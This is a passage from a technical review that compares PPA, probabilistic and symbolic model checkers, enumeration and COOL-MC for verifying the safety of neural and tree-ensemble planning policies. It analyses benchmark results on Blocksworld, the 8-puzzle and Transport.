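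Results from Storm, PRISM and PET therefore apply to an approximation of the original policy. Vinzent and colleagues acknowledge that the rounded model may differ from the real one, though they consider it the best basis for comparing performance that these tools allow. That seems fair for running times if the two policies visit similar numbers of states, but the rounded model would not be enough for a user who needed a guarantee for the original network.

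Besides PET, the table includes other engines that avoid building the whole model. Modest has its own implementation of FRET-LRTDP, the search that PPA runs on its abstractions. Storm's abstraction refinement groups states much as PPA does, but doesn't treat the network specially. Even an engine that visits few states has to do the neuron calculations in each one to determine which action the policy takes.

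### What PPA proved

A PPA run was complete when its interval was no wider than the step size (0.05 by default). The table gives a selection of the 32 results. The path counts come from a 2025 workshop version of the paper, in which Vinzent and colleagues reported exact numbers for the same runs.

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Filter | Interval | Seconds | Largest path set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
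| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | no | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 | 75 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | yes | [0.41, 0.65] | unfinished | 74,220 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | [0.25, 0.27] | 33 | 20 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | yes | [0.19, 1] | unfinished | 179,662 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 64 | no | [0.17, 0.19] | 7,553 | 5 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | no | [0.95, 1] | 79 | 29 |
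| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | yes | [0.95, 1] | 321 | 29 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | [0.27, 0.3] | 14,227 | 258 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | no | [0.86, 1] | unfinished | 420,997 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | [0.95, 1] | 31,376 | 29 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 64 | yes | [0.95, 1] | 9,630 | 209,271 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 16 | no | [0.1, 1] | unfinished | 2 |
| Transport | 16 | no | [0.1, 1] | unfinished | 2 |

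Only six of the 16 completed runs ended with an upper bound below 1. All six concern Blocksworld policies without a filter, five with four blocks and one with six blocks. Their bounds place the unsafety probability between 0.17 and 0.41. In the other ten runs, the lower bound is at least 0.95 and the upper bound is 1. An upper bound of 1 holds for any probability, so the tool completed these runs by raising the lower bound, which it did by finding enough real ways to become unsafe.

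The path counts suggest that so many policies are this unsafe because they keep moving blocks. In six of the ten runs, the largest set has exactly 29 paths, even though the networks differ in size and some problems have six blocks and others eight. Suppose a run starts with a full table, each move drops its block with probability 0.1, and the policy never stops moving blocks. There is then one unsafe path for each possible time of the first drop, and the probability of a drop within n moves is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.95 at n = 29.

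The same formula gives 0.19 for two moves, 0.27 for three and 0.41 for five, which are the upper bounds in the completed runs for the three cost-ignoring policies with four blocks. If this reading is correct, many of the larger policies loop from at least one start state and will eventually drop a block, so their true unsafety probability is 1. They may still behave well from other start states.

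Of the 16 unfinished runs, ten ended at [0.1, 1], including all four for Transport and six of the eight for the 8-puzzle. Five others narrowed the interval to less than 0.3, which Vinzent and colleagues present as evidence that the tool gives useful results even when it can't finish. Two of those five ended at [0.86, 1] and [0.84, 1], so again only the lower bound had improved. Across all runs, finished and unfinished, PPA proved an upper bound below 1 for nine of the 32 policies. Eight of them move four blocks and one moves six.

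The most time-consuming step differed between domains. In the unfinished 8-puzzle runs, the tool spent at most 191 seconds analysing counterexamples and nearly all the remaining time building and searching abstractions. In Transport, it spent longer on counterexamples, up to 9,193 seconds, almost all of it checking whether the network allows a given path. In Blocksworld, the longest runs often got stuck listing paths. For the six-block policy with 420,997 paths, the tool spent 43,043 of the run's 43,200 seconds on counterexample analysis.

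Including probabilities added little to the time needed to build an abstraction. Vinzent and colleagues built abstractions with fixed sets of conditions, first with probabilities and then with each random event replaced by a free choice, and the two versions took similar amounts of time. They suggest this is because an action usually has only a few possible outcomes. Changing the step size to 0.01 or 0.1, or the initial threshold from 0 to 1, also made little difference to running times overall.

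### The cost of the applicability filter

Nine of the 13 runs with a filter did not finish, compared with seven of the 19 without one. Twelve combinations of domain, network size and cost setting were run both with and without the filter, so they can be compared more directly. PPA completed both versions in three cases, and the filter made those runs four to nine times as long. The largest increase was for a cost-aware policy with six blocks, from 4,121 to 38,289 seconds. In four cases, all with four blocks, PPA completed only the version without the filter. In the remaining five, it completed neither.

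The filter lengthened the solver's queries and also made counterexamples far larger in this experiment. For one network with four blocks, the largest path set grew from 75 to 74,220. Vinzent and colleagues observe that filtered policies tend to produce many paths of low probability. This is possibly because an unfiltered policy often ends its run by picking an action that doesn't apply, whereas a filtered policy keeps going as long as any action applies. Longer runs spread the same probability over more paths.

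These failures matter because policies are normally filtered, which, as Vinzent and Hoffmann point out, spares the network from having to learn which actions apply. The four filtered policies that PPA completed all ended at [0.95, 1]. The most useful upper bound for a filtered policy came from an unfinished run, which reached [0.34, 0.42] for a cost-aware network with four blocks. A network of the same size without the filter reached [0.34, 0.36] in 44 seconds, so stalling on actions that don't apply can't account for much of the unfiltered policy's safety. The policy with the lowest upper bound, 0.19, has no filtered result for comparison.

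### One threshold or all of them

Vinzent and colleagues also compared the incremental mode with separate runs at fixed thresholds. The next table shows the results for three policies that move four blocks. Each cell gives the answer, then the fixed mode's running time in seconds, then the time at which the incremental mode had reached an answer for the same threshold.

| Threshold | 64 neurons, cost-ignoring | 32 neurons, cost-aware | 32 neurons, cost-aware, filter |
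|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unsafe, 7,119 / 7,553 | unsafe, 345 / 375 | unsafe, 901 / 920 |
| 0.1 | unsafe, 7,149 / 7,553 | unsafe, 399 / 631 | unsafe, 906 / 920 |
| 0.2 | safe, 7,130 / 7,553 | unsafe, 428 / 667 | neither finished |
| 0.3 | safe, 7,258 / 7,553 | safe, 805 / 1,145 | neither finished |
| 0.5 | safe, 7,279 / 7,553 | safe, 399 / 1,145 | safe, unfinished / 2,056 |

The cost-aware policy without a filter has an unsafety probability between 0.27 and 0.28. For this policy, the tool proved a threshold of 0.5 in about a third of the time that the incremental mode took. But a user who doesn't know in advance which threshold to check would save time with the incremental mode. Six separate runs for this policy, at the thresholds in the table and at 0.05, took 2,968 seconds in total, while one incremental run settled all six in 1,145 seconds.

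The times also show how the interval shrinks during a run. With the 64-neuron network, the incremental mode settled every threshold only when it finished, at 7,553 seconds. Until then it had confirmed no unsafe path and its upper bound was above 0.5, so a user who stopped it after two hours would have learned almost nothing. For the cost-aware policy without a filter, the lower bound rose in stages, but the upper bound stayed above 0.5 until the last round. This late drop in the upper bound probably explains why only three of the 16 unfinished runs have one below 1. An abstraction may need nearly all of its conditions to rule out the last spurious route to an unsafe state.

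### The one problem a model checker solved

Every configuration of every model checker ran out of time or memory on every problem, except that Storm's explicit engine solved the six-block problem with a cost-ignoring policy, 16 neurons per layer and no filter. Storm took 180 seconds, while PPA took less than 80 seconds with each of the three step sizes.

Storm calculates a single number, whereas PPA returned an interval, but the difference in precision is small here because PPA's interval was at most 0.01 wide with a step size of 0.01. The interval also applied to the original network instead of a rounded one. The problem was easy for PPA, because the policy is almost certain to become unsafe and a few dozen paths are enough to show it.

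Oddly, Storm solved a problem with six blocks but none with four, even for networks of the same size. A model checker only has to visit the states the policy can reach, and a policy that repeats the same few moves reaches few. The 29 paths are consistent with such a policy. If that is the explanation, the size of the policy-restricted system matters more than the number of blocks, and a better policy could be harder to model-check because it does more before finishing.

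A factor of about two on a single problem is also weak evidence of which method is faster. If the encoding turned each decision into a chain of 33 or more states, as it would with one step per neuron in this network, Storm may have spent most of its 180 seconds on neuron arithmetic. Storm could plausibly have finished before PPA on a version of the same model without those states.

### Memory, encoding and the choice of problems

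The 4 GB memory limit probably hurt the model checkers more than it hurt PPA. Memory was already Storm's main obstacle in the tests by Hensel and colleagues, and Vinzent and colleagues allowed a third as much memory and 24 times as much time. These limits suit PPA, which makes slow solver calls and stores relatively few groups of states. However, Vinzent and Hoffmann had already used the same limits in 2024, when they tested only versions of PPA.

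Vinzent and colleagues report that each configuration exceeded either the time or the memory limit, but not which one. Some of the smaller problems might have been solvable with 64 GB, which holds sixteen times as many states. But larger problems would soon have outgrown the extra memory, since eight blocks have about 97 times as many arrangements as six, before counting any other variables.

The encoding is more open to doubt. Vinzent and colleagues call the experiment a first comparison and describe their encodings as straightforward. In the workshop version they concluded that PPA is "superior", but in the 2026 version they concluded that the encodings are "ineffective". The later conclusion fits the evidence better, because the experiment tests the model checkers with one way of encoding the network and can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the planning problem and how much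 from storing neurons.

PRISM's language has a maximum function, and max(x, 0) is a ReLU, so in principle a modeller could write the whole network as a nested formula over the original state variables instead of storing neuron values. For two layers of 64 neurons, the formula for each action's score would contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms for neurons in the first layer. It would be slow to evaluate, but it would add no states and would not require rounding neuron values to integers. A symbolic engine would probably still struggle with this encoding, but it would be a fairer test for explicit engines.

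A policy can also be checked without encoding its network. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, queries the policy for its action in each state it reaches and adds only that action's successors. The 2026 experiment includes no tool of this kind, so its result applies to users who translate a network into a model checker's language in the obvious way. For them, the result is close to conclusive on problems of this size.

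The experiment also doesn't show how PPA performs on nearly safe policies. The lowest upper bound it proved in the 32 runs in 2026 is 0.19, so the policy could still fail almost one time in five from the worst start state. An engineer would usually want a bound of one in a thousand or less. Violations of such a small threshold are easier to confirm, because a few paths are enough to exceed it, but proving that a policy meets it is harder, because the abstraction must exclude almost every spurious route to an unsafe state. PPA may still be able to prove very low bounds, since it proved some policies completely safe in the 2024 tests without probabilities.

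Finally, the problems come from the group that develops PPA. The group's 2022 experiments also included Racetrack, which the 2026 comparison leaves out. Racetrack was the only one of the four domains that the group had not adapted itself. PPA has had several years of improvements on the other three, while the model checkers were being run on them for the first time. However, the group chose the five model checkers from the Quantitative Verification Competition, an event for such tools, and one co-author, Hermanns, helped create Modest. The group has also published its tool and all the experiments, so the developers of the other model checkers could try better encodings on the same problems.

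## The same planning benchmarks without probabilities: enumeration, bounded checking and nuXmv

The 2026 comparison did not establish why the model checkers failed. The planning problems may have too many states for such tools, or the network encodings may have made otherwise manageable problems too hard. Two earlier experiments help distinguish these explanations by comparing PPA with other methods on versions of the same problems without probabilities. In these versions, the adversary also decides whether each accident happens, so the only question is whether the policy can ever reach an unsafe state.

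### Running the network on every reachable state

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues tested a method they called explicit enumeration. The program lists the start states, runs the network on each one, computes every possible outcome of the chosen action, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It records visited states so that it never processes one twice. A probabilistic model checker's explicit engine does much the same before it computes probabilities, but this program calls the network directly, so a poor encoding of the network can't explain a failure.

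The test covered Blocksworld with six and eight blocks, the 8-puzzle, Transport and Racetrack. In Racetrack, a car drives around a track on a grid, and a state is unsafe if the car has hit a wall. Enumeration took less than a second for each Racetrack policy. On every other problem, it exceeded the 4 GB memory limit.

Outside Transport, the number of start states did not cause this. In Blocksworld, a block may start only on the table or on a higher-numbered block, so each way of dividing the blocks into stacks gives exactly one arrangement. Six blocks can be divided in 203 ways, one of which is unsafe because all six blocks are on the table, so there are 202 start states. Vinzent and colleagues list 4,139 start states for eight blocks, 4,900 for the 8-puzzle, and more than 11.7 million for Transport, which has ten locations and 15 packages.

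A likelier cause in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle is that the model has a separate variable for the cost of moving each block or tile, which rises with each failed move. If each of the eight tiles had a cost from 0 to 3, the puzzle's 362,880 arrangements would become 362,880 × 4⁸, or about 24 billion states.

Some of this growth is avoidable. A cost-ignoring policy never reads the counters, and the unsafe condition doesn't depend on them, so an engineer could delete them from the model and let any move fail at any time. The 8-puzzle would then have at most 362,880 states, and enumeration would probably take seconds. This shortcut doesn't work for a cost-aware policy, because the costs can change which action the network picks.

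The result suggests that an explicit engine would have failed on many of the 2026 problems even with a perfect encoding, because adding probabilities to an adversary's choices does not reduce the number of states a policy can reach, as long as every outcome remains possible. But Storm solved one six-block problem in 2026, and the 2022 test had no four-block problems. Four blocks have only 73 arrangements, so an explicit engine that called the network might have handled them, even with the counters. Most of PPA's useful upper bounds in 2026 were for four blocks, so the 2022 test leaves out the problems where the encoding matters most.

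### Searching runs of limited length

The second baseline in 2022 was bounded model checking, which uses an SMT solver to check whether any run of a given length ends in an unsafe state. If none does, it adds a step and checks again. The formula needs a copy of the network for every step, so with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a four-step query already contains 512 ReLUs.

The table gives results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, in that order. The last column shows how many steps the method had checked when it ran out of time. Vinzent and colleagues let the method continue after it found an unsafe run, to see how many steps it could check.

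| Problem | Steps in shortest unsafe run | Seconds to find it | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3, 3, 3 | 37, 40, 317 | 12, 11, 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | none found | – | 6, 5, 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | none found | – | 5, 5, 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 2, –, – | 73, –, – | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | none found | – | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1, 1, – | 57, 20,548, – | 2, 1, 0 |

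Bounded checking found some short unsafe runs, but in 12 hours it got no further than six moves ahead in Blocksworld. For the largest 8-puzzle and Transport networks, it couldn't finish checking even one move. None of these checks proves a policy safe, because a policy that is safe for six moves may still fail on the seventh.

### Why a middling number of conditions was fastest

In 2022, PPA could not yet choose its own conditions, so Vinzent and colleagues supplied conditions that compare one variable with one number. They added more in stages until every state had its own group. Running time typically fell at first, as the regions the solver had to analyse became smaller, and then rose with the number of groups.

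In two Blocksworld problems, the minimum came at 40% and 56% of the full set of conditions. At both points the abstraction recorded everything about the state except the costs, and this was enough to prove the policies safe from every start state. PPA could therefore leave out the cost counters that probably overwhelmed enumeration, even for the six-block policy, which takes them as input. For that policy, the solver had to check whether any combination of costs would make the network pick a dangerous move.

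On Racetrack, the result was the opposite. PPA proved nothing safe until it had every condition, and by then each group held only one state. It was then doing the same work as enumeration, but with a solver call in place of a quick evaluation of the network.

The 8-puzzle shows why PPA, given enough conditions, was often faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, which leaves the policy out. Without a policy, the adversary can slide any tile next to the gap and eventually reach most of the arrangements, whereas a policy allows only one slide in each state. If a failed move leaves the tile where it was, a policy that ignores cost repeats the move until it works, so each start leads to a single sequence of arrangements. The verifier then has far fewer groups to build. This advantage mostly disappears when there are few conditions, because the groups are larger and each is likely to contain,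 for every action, some state where the network picks it. Vinzent and colleagues caution that the finding depends on the networks being small.

### Automatic refinement against nuXmv

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues added automatic refinement to PPA and compared it with nuXmv, an established model checker for systems without probabilities. They translated each network into constraints in nuXmv's input language and tried six of its methods. Two were forms of bounded model checking and two of predicate abstraction. The fifth starts with a few variables and adds others as needed. The sixth, IC3, gradually builds a description that covers every reachable state and no unsafe one. All except basic bounded checking can in principle prove safety.

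The benchmark set had 27 policies, and each run again had 12 hours and 4 GB. PPA proved 14 policies safe and six unsafe, and ran out of time on seven. The nuXmv methods found the same six unsafe policies but proved none safe. IC3 and one of the two forms of predicate abstraction did not finish on any policy.

PPA's proofs took between 9 seconds, for a four-block policy, and 42,286 seconds, for an 8-puzzle policy, about 15 minutes short of the limit. A change in the search let PPA solve seven more problems. The tool now stops building an abstraction when it finds an unsafe path, and it first searches the groups whose conditions most resemble those of an unsafe state. For one unsafe eight-block policy, this change cut the time from 28,757 to 169 seconds.

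The six unsafe policies give a more even picture.

| Unsafe policy | Neurons per layer | Steps to unsafe state | PPA, seconds | Best nuXmv method, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 16 | 2 | 280.5 | 16.5 |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | 2 | 169.2 | 7.8 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 16 | 4 | 8,039.2 | 811.4 |
| Transport | 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 245.7 |
| Transport | 32 | 1 | 63.7 | 1,500.1 |
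| Transport | 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 15.7 |

One unsafe run is enough to prove a policy unsafe. For the first policy in the table, the bounded checker needs a formula with two copies of a small network, and any solution ends the search. PPA starts with no conditions and must first rule out shorter paths that exist only in the abstraction. It needed 26 rounds and 50 conditions to confirm a two-step run.

In Transport, one step is enough to reach an unsafe state, so PPA has less to rule out. The hard part is finding a start state, among millions, from which the network drives an overloaded truck onto the bridge. nuXmv searches for it through the constraints that describe the network. PPA picks a candidate, runs the network on it, and refines the abstraction if the candidate fails. Running the network takes almost no time, which probably explains why PPA was 11 to 189 times as fast as the best nuXmv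 method.

A proof of safety has to cover runs of every length, so the tool must find a set of states that contains all the start states and no unsafe ones, and show that the policy can never leave it. PPA does this one transition at a time, with a solver made for neural networks. The nuXmv methods have to find such a set with general solvers, and every neuron adds a case distinction.

Vinzent and colleagues attribute these failures to the neural network. Because nuXmv's own predicate abstraction performed poorly, they conclude that refinement is not feasible for neural policies without techniques designed for networks. The number of states can't fully explain the failures, because nuXmv doesn't store states one by one.

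### Leaving out Racetrack

The 2023 experiment used the 2022 domains except Racetrack, which Vinzent and colleagues excluded because its state space is small enough to enumerate easily. This makes sense for a study of hard problems, since a sophisticated verifier adds little where a simple program takes less than a second.

However, enumeration had succeeded only on Racetrack, where PPA had done badly. Removing Racetrack left only domains on which enumeration had failed, and the 2023 experiment no longer ran enumeration. The 2023 results alone therefore do not show that PPA can be much worse than enumeration on a small system.

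The 2026 comparison used the same selection, although Racetrack would have suited it well. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues had to leave out the slippery road found in some versions of Racetrack, because an adversary who can make every action fail will always crash the car. When slipping has a probability, each policy has a meaningful crash probability. Racetrack would also have few enough states that a model checker's results would depend mainly on how it handled the network.

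### Later uses of the same problems

In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann verified the same 27 policies with an applicability filter, so that a policy could no longer stay safe by picking an action that doesn't apply. Of the 14 policies that PPA had proved safe in 2023, eight were still provably safe with the filter, two were unsafe, and verification ran out of time or memory on the other four. The two unsafe policies were the only 8-puzzle policies that PPA had proved safe.

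Jain, Cascioli and colleagues dropped the 8-puzzle from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) for a related reason. They report that its neural policies never reach the goal, and they could not train a reasonable replacement. The 2026 comparison still included eight 8-puzzle problems. A policy that never solves the puzzle can be a valid test of a verifier's speed, but we can learn little from it about policies that anyone would use.

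Jain and colleagues added problems of their own, including Beluga, in which parts for Airbus aircraft arrive by plane and wait in racks until the factory needs them. In 2025, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues used the benchmark family for fuzzing, which means running a policy on many generated inputs to look for failures.

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt et al., 2026) uses 26 problems from the fuzzing study to test networks whose hidden neurons compute logical formulas, such as "x = 3 and y ≤ 5", instead of weighted sums. With 24 hours and 16 GB for each, PPA reached an answer for only five of the 26 ordinary networks. It reached one for 12 or 16 of the formula networks, depending on the training method. The networks that were easier to verify were often worse at reaching the goal.

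For 18 of the 21 ordinary networks that PPA could not settle, sampling runs of the policy found an unsafe run. Like bounded checking, sampling can't prove safety but may find a violation faster. The set also includes three Beluga problems for which Putrich and colleagues give lower bounds of 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶ states. If the true numbers are close to these bounds, enumeration could probably handle all three, and the reason for leaving out Racetrack would apply to them too.

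### Replacing the network with decision trees

The clearest test of the two explanations is to keep the planning problems the same and change the kind of policy. Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate neural policies. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether v is below 3, and outputs a score for each action. An ensemble adds up the scores from several trees and picks the action with the highest total. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks, and PPA typically verified them orders of magnitude faster.

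*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) verifies additive tree ensemble policies without abstraction. Its program stores the set of reachable states as a decision diagram and expands it one step at a time until it finds an unsafe state or no new states. Adding up the trees can produce very large diagrams, and some versions of the program ran out of memory when they computed the policy's choices for all states in advance. The best version computes them only for the states it has just reached.

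The version that uses diagrams solved 27 of 30 problems within 12 hours and 4 GB, and PPA solved 26. The difference in speed was larger. For one cost-aware policy with six blocks, the diagram version took 12 seconds and PPA took 2,118 seconds. For one with eight blocks, the diagram version took 10 seconds and PPA did not finish. The search followed some four-block policies for more than 160 steps, whereas bounded checking reached four to six steps on neural Blocksworld policies.

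Decision diagrams can therefore handle many of these state spaces, even with move costs, if the policy has a suitable form. So the neural network, rather than the state spaces, more likely caused the symbolic engines of Storm and PRISM to fail in 2026, although they also had to compute probabilities, which can make diagrams grow. For explicit engines, the 2022 enumeration results still suggest that the number of states was the problem.

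Jain and colleagues ran nuXmv on tree ensembles and found it "highly complementary" to PPA, but the nuXmv method closest to PPA still failed on every problem. Its failure on neural policies may therefore have had causes other than the network, which also weakens one argument from 2023.

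## Calling the network instead of encoding it: COOL-MC and statistical model checking

A model checker needs the action the policy picks in each state, but not the details of how the network computes it. A program that explores states one at a time can therefore call the network whenever it needs an action. COOL-MC does this for Storm. Statistical model checkers also call the network as they go, but they simulate random runs instead of storing the states. Vinzent and colleagues tried neither approach in the 2026 comparison.

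### Building the Markov chain one call at a time

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced COOL-MC for people who want to verify reinforcement learning policies at any stage of training. The user supplies a system in PRISM's language, a trained policy and a property, such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state. COOL-MC passes the initial state to the network, which chooses an action, and then adds every state that action can lead to, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state, but doesn't explore past states that already settle the property. When no new states remain, the induced Markov chain is complete, and Storm solves it like any other model.

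In the block example, COOL-MC first calls the network at t = 0 and d = 0. The network picks "move", so COOL-MC adds the state with t = 1 and no drops (probability 0.9) and the state with t = 1 and one drop (probability 0.1). It would end up with nine states but only seven calls, because in two of the states the second block has already fallen.

Unlike a network encoding, which can turn each decision into more than a hundred states, COOL-MC adds no states for the network, whatever its size, and doesn't round the neuron values. A larger network only makes each call to it slower, roughly in proportion to its number of weights.

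PPA is far more sensitive to network size, and the largest networks in the 2026 comparison had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In the same year, COOL-MC verified a policy with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, which has nearly 200 times as many weights between hidden layers.

Calling the network works for any type of network, because COOL-MC needs only its output. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), PPA's limitations include that it needs access to the network's internals and that most of its optimisations apply only to ReLUs. COOL-MC does require a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone, and a system with discrete states and actions.

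### State counts and running times

Gross and colleagues tested the 2022 version of COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table compares the full model, which leaves out the policy, with the chain that COOL-MC built.

| Environment | States, full model | States, chain | Transitions, full model | Transitions, chain | Seconds to build | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 4.8 | 0 |
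| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

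The policy removed almost all the states in the taxi problem, where a car that follows one policy takes few routes. It removed very few in collision avoidance, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The 10 × 10 chain has 100³ states, one for every combination of the three positions, so the policy removed none. Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 model. The policy cut the number of transitions by three quarters, which was enough for Storm to solve the chain.

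On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC finished building the chain, but the check then failed. The tool probably ran out of memory, since Gross and colleagues give 11 × 11 as the largest grid it could handle without doing so. The collision runs checked the expected number of steps before a collision, which was 471 on the 10 × 10 grid. Because this number is finite, a collision is certain to happen eventually, so the policy's unsafety probability is 1.

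Building the model took more than 90% of the time in every problem that needed more than a minute. COOL-MC added about 50 to 450 states per second, which is slow for a model checker.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to policies that sample actions from probabilities that the network computes. The original tool had replaced such a policy with one that always takes the most probable action. The new version follows every action with a probability above zero and weights its outcomes by that probability. Gross and Spieker compared both versions with a baseline in which Storm builds and checks the whole model without a policy.

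| Environment | Most probable action: states / seconds / result | All actions: states / seconds / result | Whole model: states / seconds / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaching the goal | 123 / 2.5 / 0.7 | 496 / 11 / 0.7 | 496 / 0.06 / 1 |
| Crazy Climber, collision | 8,192 / 146 / 0 | 40,960 / 1,313 / 1 | 40,960 / 0.4 / 1 |
| Avoidance, collision within 100 steps | 625 / 1.5 / 0.84 | 15,625 / 1,325 / 0.84 | 15,625 / 2.0 / 1 |

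In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the simplified policy never collides, but the real one always does. A safety guarantee for the simplified policy would therefore be worthless if the real one were deployed.

Checking the whole model was much faster, but the result is the highest probability under any policy, which was 1 every time and so gives no information about the trained policy. In the avoidance problem, the whole model had as many states as the stochastic policy's chain and more transitions, yet Storm needed only 2 seconds for it, while COOL-MC needed 1,325 seconds for the chain. Storing and solving the chain therefore can't account for much of that time. Neither can the network's arithmetic, because a network with two layers of 64 neurons should take microseconds per state, and COOL-MC took 85 milliseconds. Most of the time must go into passing states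 back and forth between the programs and the associated bookkeeping. Sending the network many states at once would probably reduce it a great deal.

Gross and Spieker expect the whole-model approach to run out of memory sooner than theirs. This is plausible because the whole model had 1.4 to 1.7 times as many transitions, but no run in their experiment came close enough to a limit to test this prediction. If a policy gives every action some probability, it can reach every state the full model can, so restricting the system to that policy loses most of its advantage.

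Three case studies from 2026 used a machine with 16 GB. In one of them, *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-Bridge Network Maintenance*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and it took 51 seconds to build and check. The probability that some bridge fails is 0.0355 under the trained policy and 0 under the best possible policy.

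COOL-MC handled about 545 states per second in this study. The 2024 Crazy Climber run used the same type of processor and a network of similar size but handled only about 56 states per second, so network size is not the main reason for the difference. Gross also ran tests that altered one of the network's inputs, such as the year within the budget cycle. These tests took 1,788 to 2,540 seconds for chains of about the same size, roughly fifty times as long per state with the same network.

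The number of states saved varied widely between studies. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model of intensive-care treatment derived from about 17,000 patient records. A patient's condition changes so unpredictably that the policy can reach all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045. By contrast, in *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management*, Gross (2026) found that a policy for ordering blood platelets reaches only 5,209 of 1,684,220 states. That policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps.

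In the sepsis study, calling the network also allowed Gross to keep the clinical measurements out of the PRISM model. The network reads 47 measurements, and writing them all into the model produced files of several gigabytes, which exhausted the memory before a model checker could load them. Gross instead numbered the states and had COOL-MC look up the measurements each time it called the network. Encoding the network would have required the measurements to be in the model.

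The three studies show that the method works on realistic problems with large networks. In all three, however, Storm could also solve the full model, which is how Gross knew what the best possible policy would achieve. The 10 × 10 grid from 2022 is still the clearest case where the method solved a problem that Storm could not solve without it.

### Many start states and open choices

The bridge study's 0.0355 is an average over 27 equally likely starting combinations, since each bridge starts in one of three conditions drawn at random. The unsafety probability is instead the value for the worst combination. If all the failures came from one combination, its failure probability would be 27 × 0.0355, or 0.96. The sepsis model also averages over incoming patients.

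This is easy to correct, because Storm's equations have an unknown V(s) for every state in the chain. The worst start has the largest of the 27 values, which Storm has to compute anyway. A large start set takes more computation only because the chain must include every start state and everything the policy can reach from it. Transport has 11.7 million start states, so at 450 states per second, COOL-MC would take seven hours to call the network on the start states alone.

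Choices left to an adversary require a different kind of model. In the case studies, an action leads to one set of outcomes with fixed probabilities. In the systems that Vinzent and colleagues verify, several actions may share the label that the network picks, as with the two grippers. The builder would have to keep each of these actions as a separate option, and Storm would find the worst combination. The builder would still need to call the network only once per state, because the adversary chooses after the network does, but it would have to follow every option, so the number of states would grow.

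COOL-MC already builds models with open choices for another purpose. If a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, for example, the tool allows every action that the network would pick at any of those levels, and Storm computes the best and worst cases. Predicate abstraction also groups values and uses the worst case, but COOL-MC groups only the network's inputs. The states stay separate, so the model doesn't shrink.

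### What calling could change in the 2026 comparison

Calling the network instead of encoding it would probably make the most difference for four blocks. If the cost of moving each block had four possible values, there would be at most 73 × 4⁴ = 18,688 combinations of arrangement and costs. At the speeds measured in 2022, COOL-MC would take between 40 seconds and about six minutes to process them, plus any time that other variables in the model might add. Storm would then return a single value instead of an interval, and a network with 64 neurons per layer would take barely longer than one with 16.

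The applicability filter, which made PPA's task much harder, would also stop being a problem. A program that calls the network at a known state can check which actions apply and take the highest-scoring of those.

Nearly all of PPA's upper bounds below 1 were for four-block problems, so a tool that calls the network might match or beat PPA on most of the problems where PPA gave a useful safety bound. The 2022 enumeration results can't rule this out because they include no four-block problems.

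They do suggest that calling the network would not let the model checkers handle larger problems, because the enumeration program that Vinzent and colleagues used also called the network directly and still ran out of memory. With four cost values per block, six blocks have up to 16.6 million states and eight blocks have 26 billion. Even with unlimited memory, COOL-MC at its faster speed would need about ten hours for six blocks and almost two years for eight.

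Calling the network could still work for policies that reach only a small part of such a state space, as the six-block policy that Storm verified in 2026 probably does. Vinzent and colleagues don't report how many states each policy reaches, so it is unknown how many of the other policies are like this.

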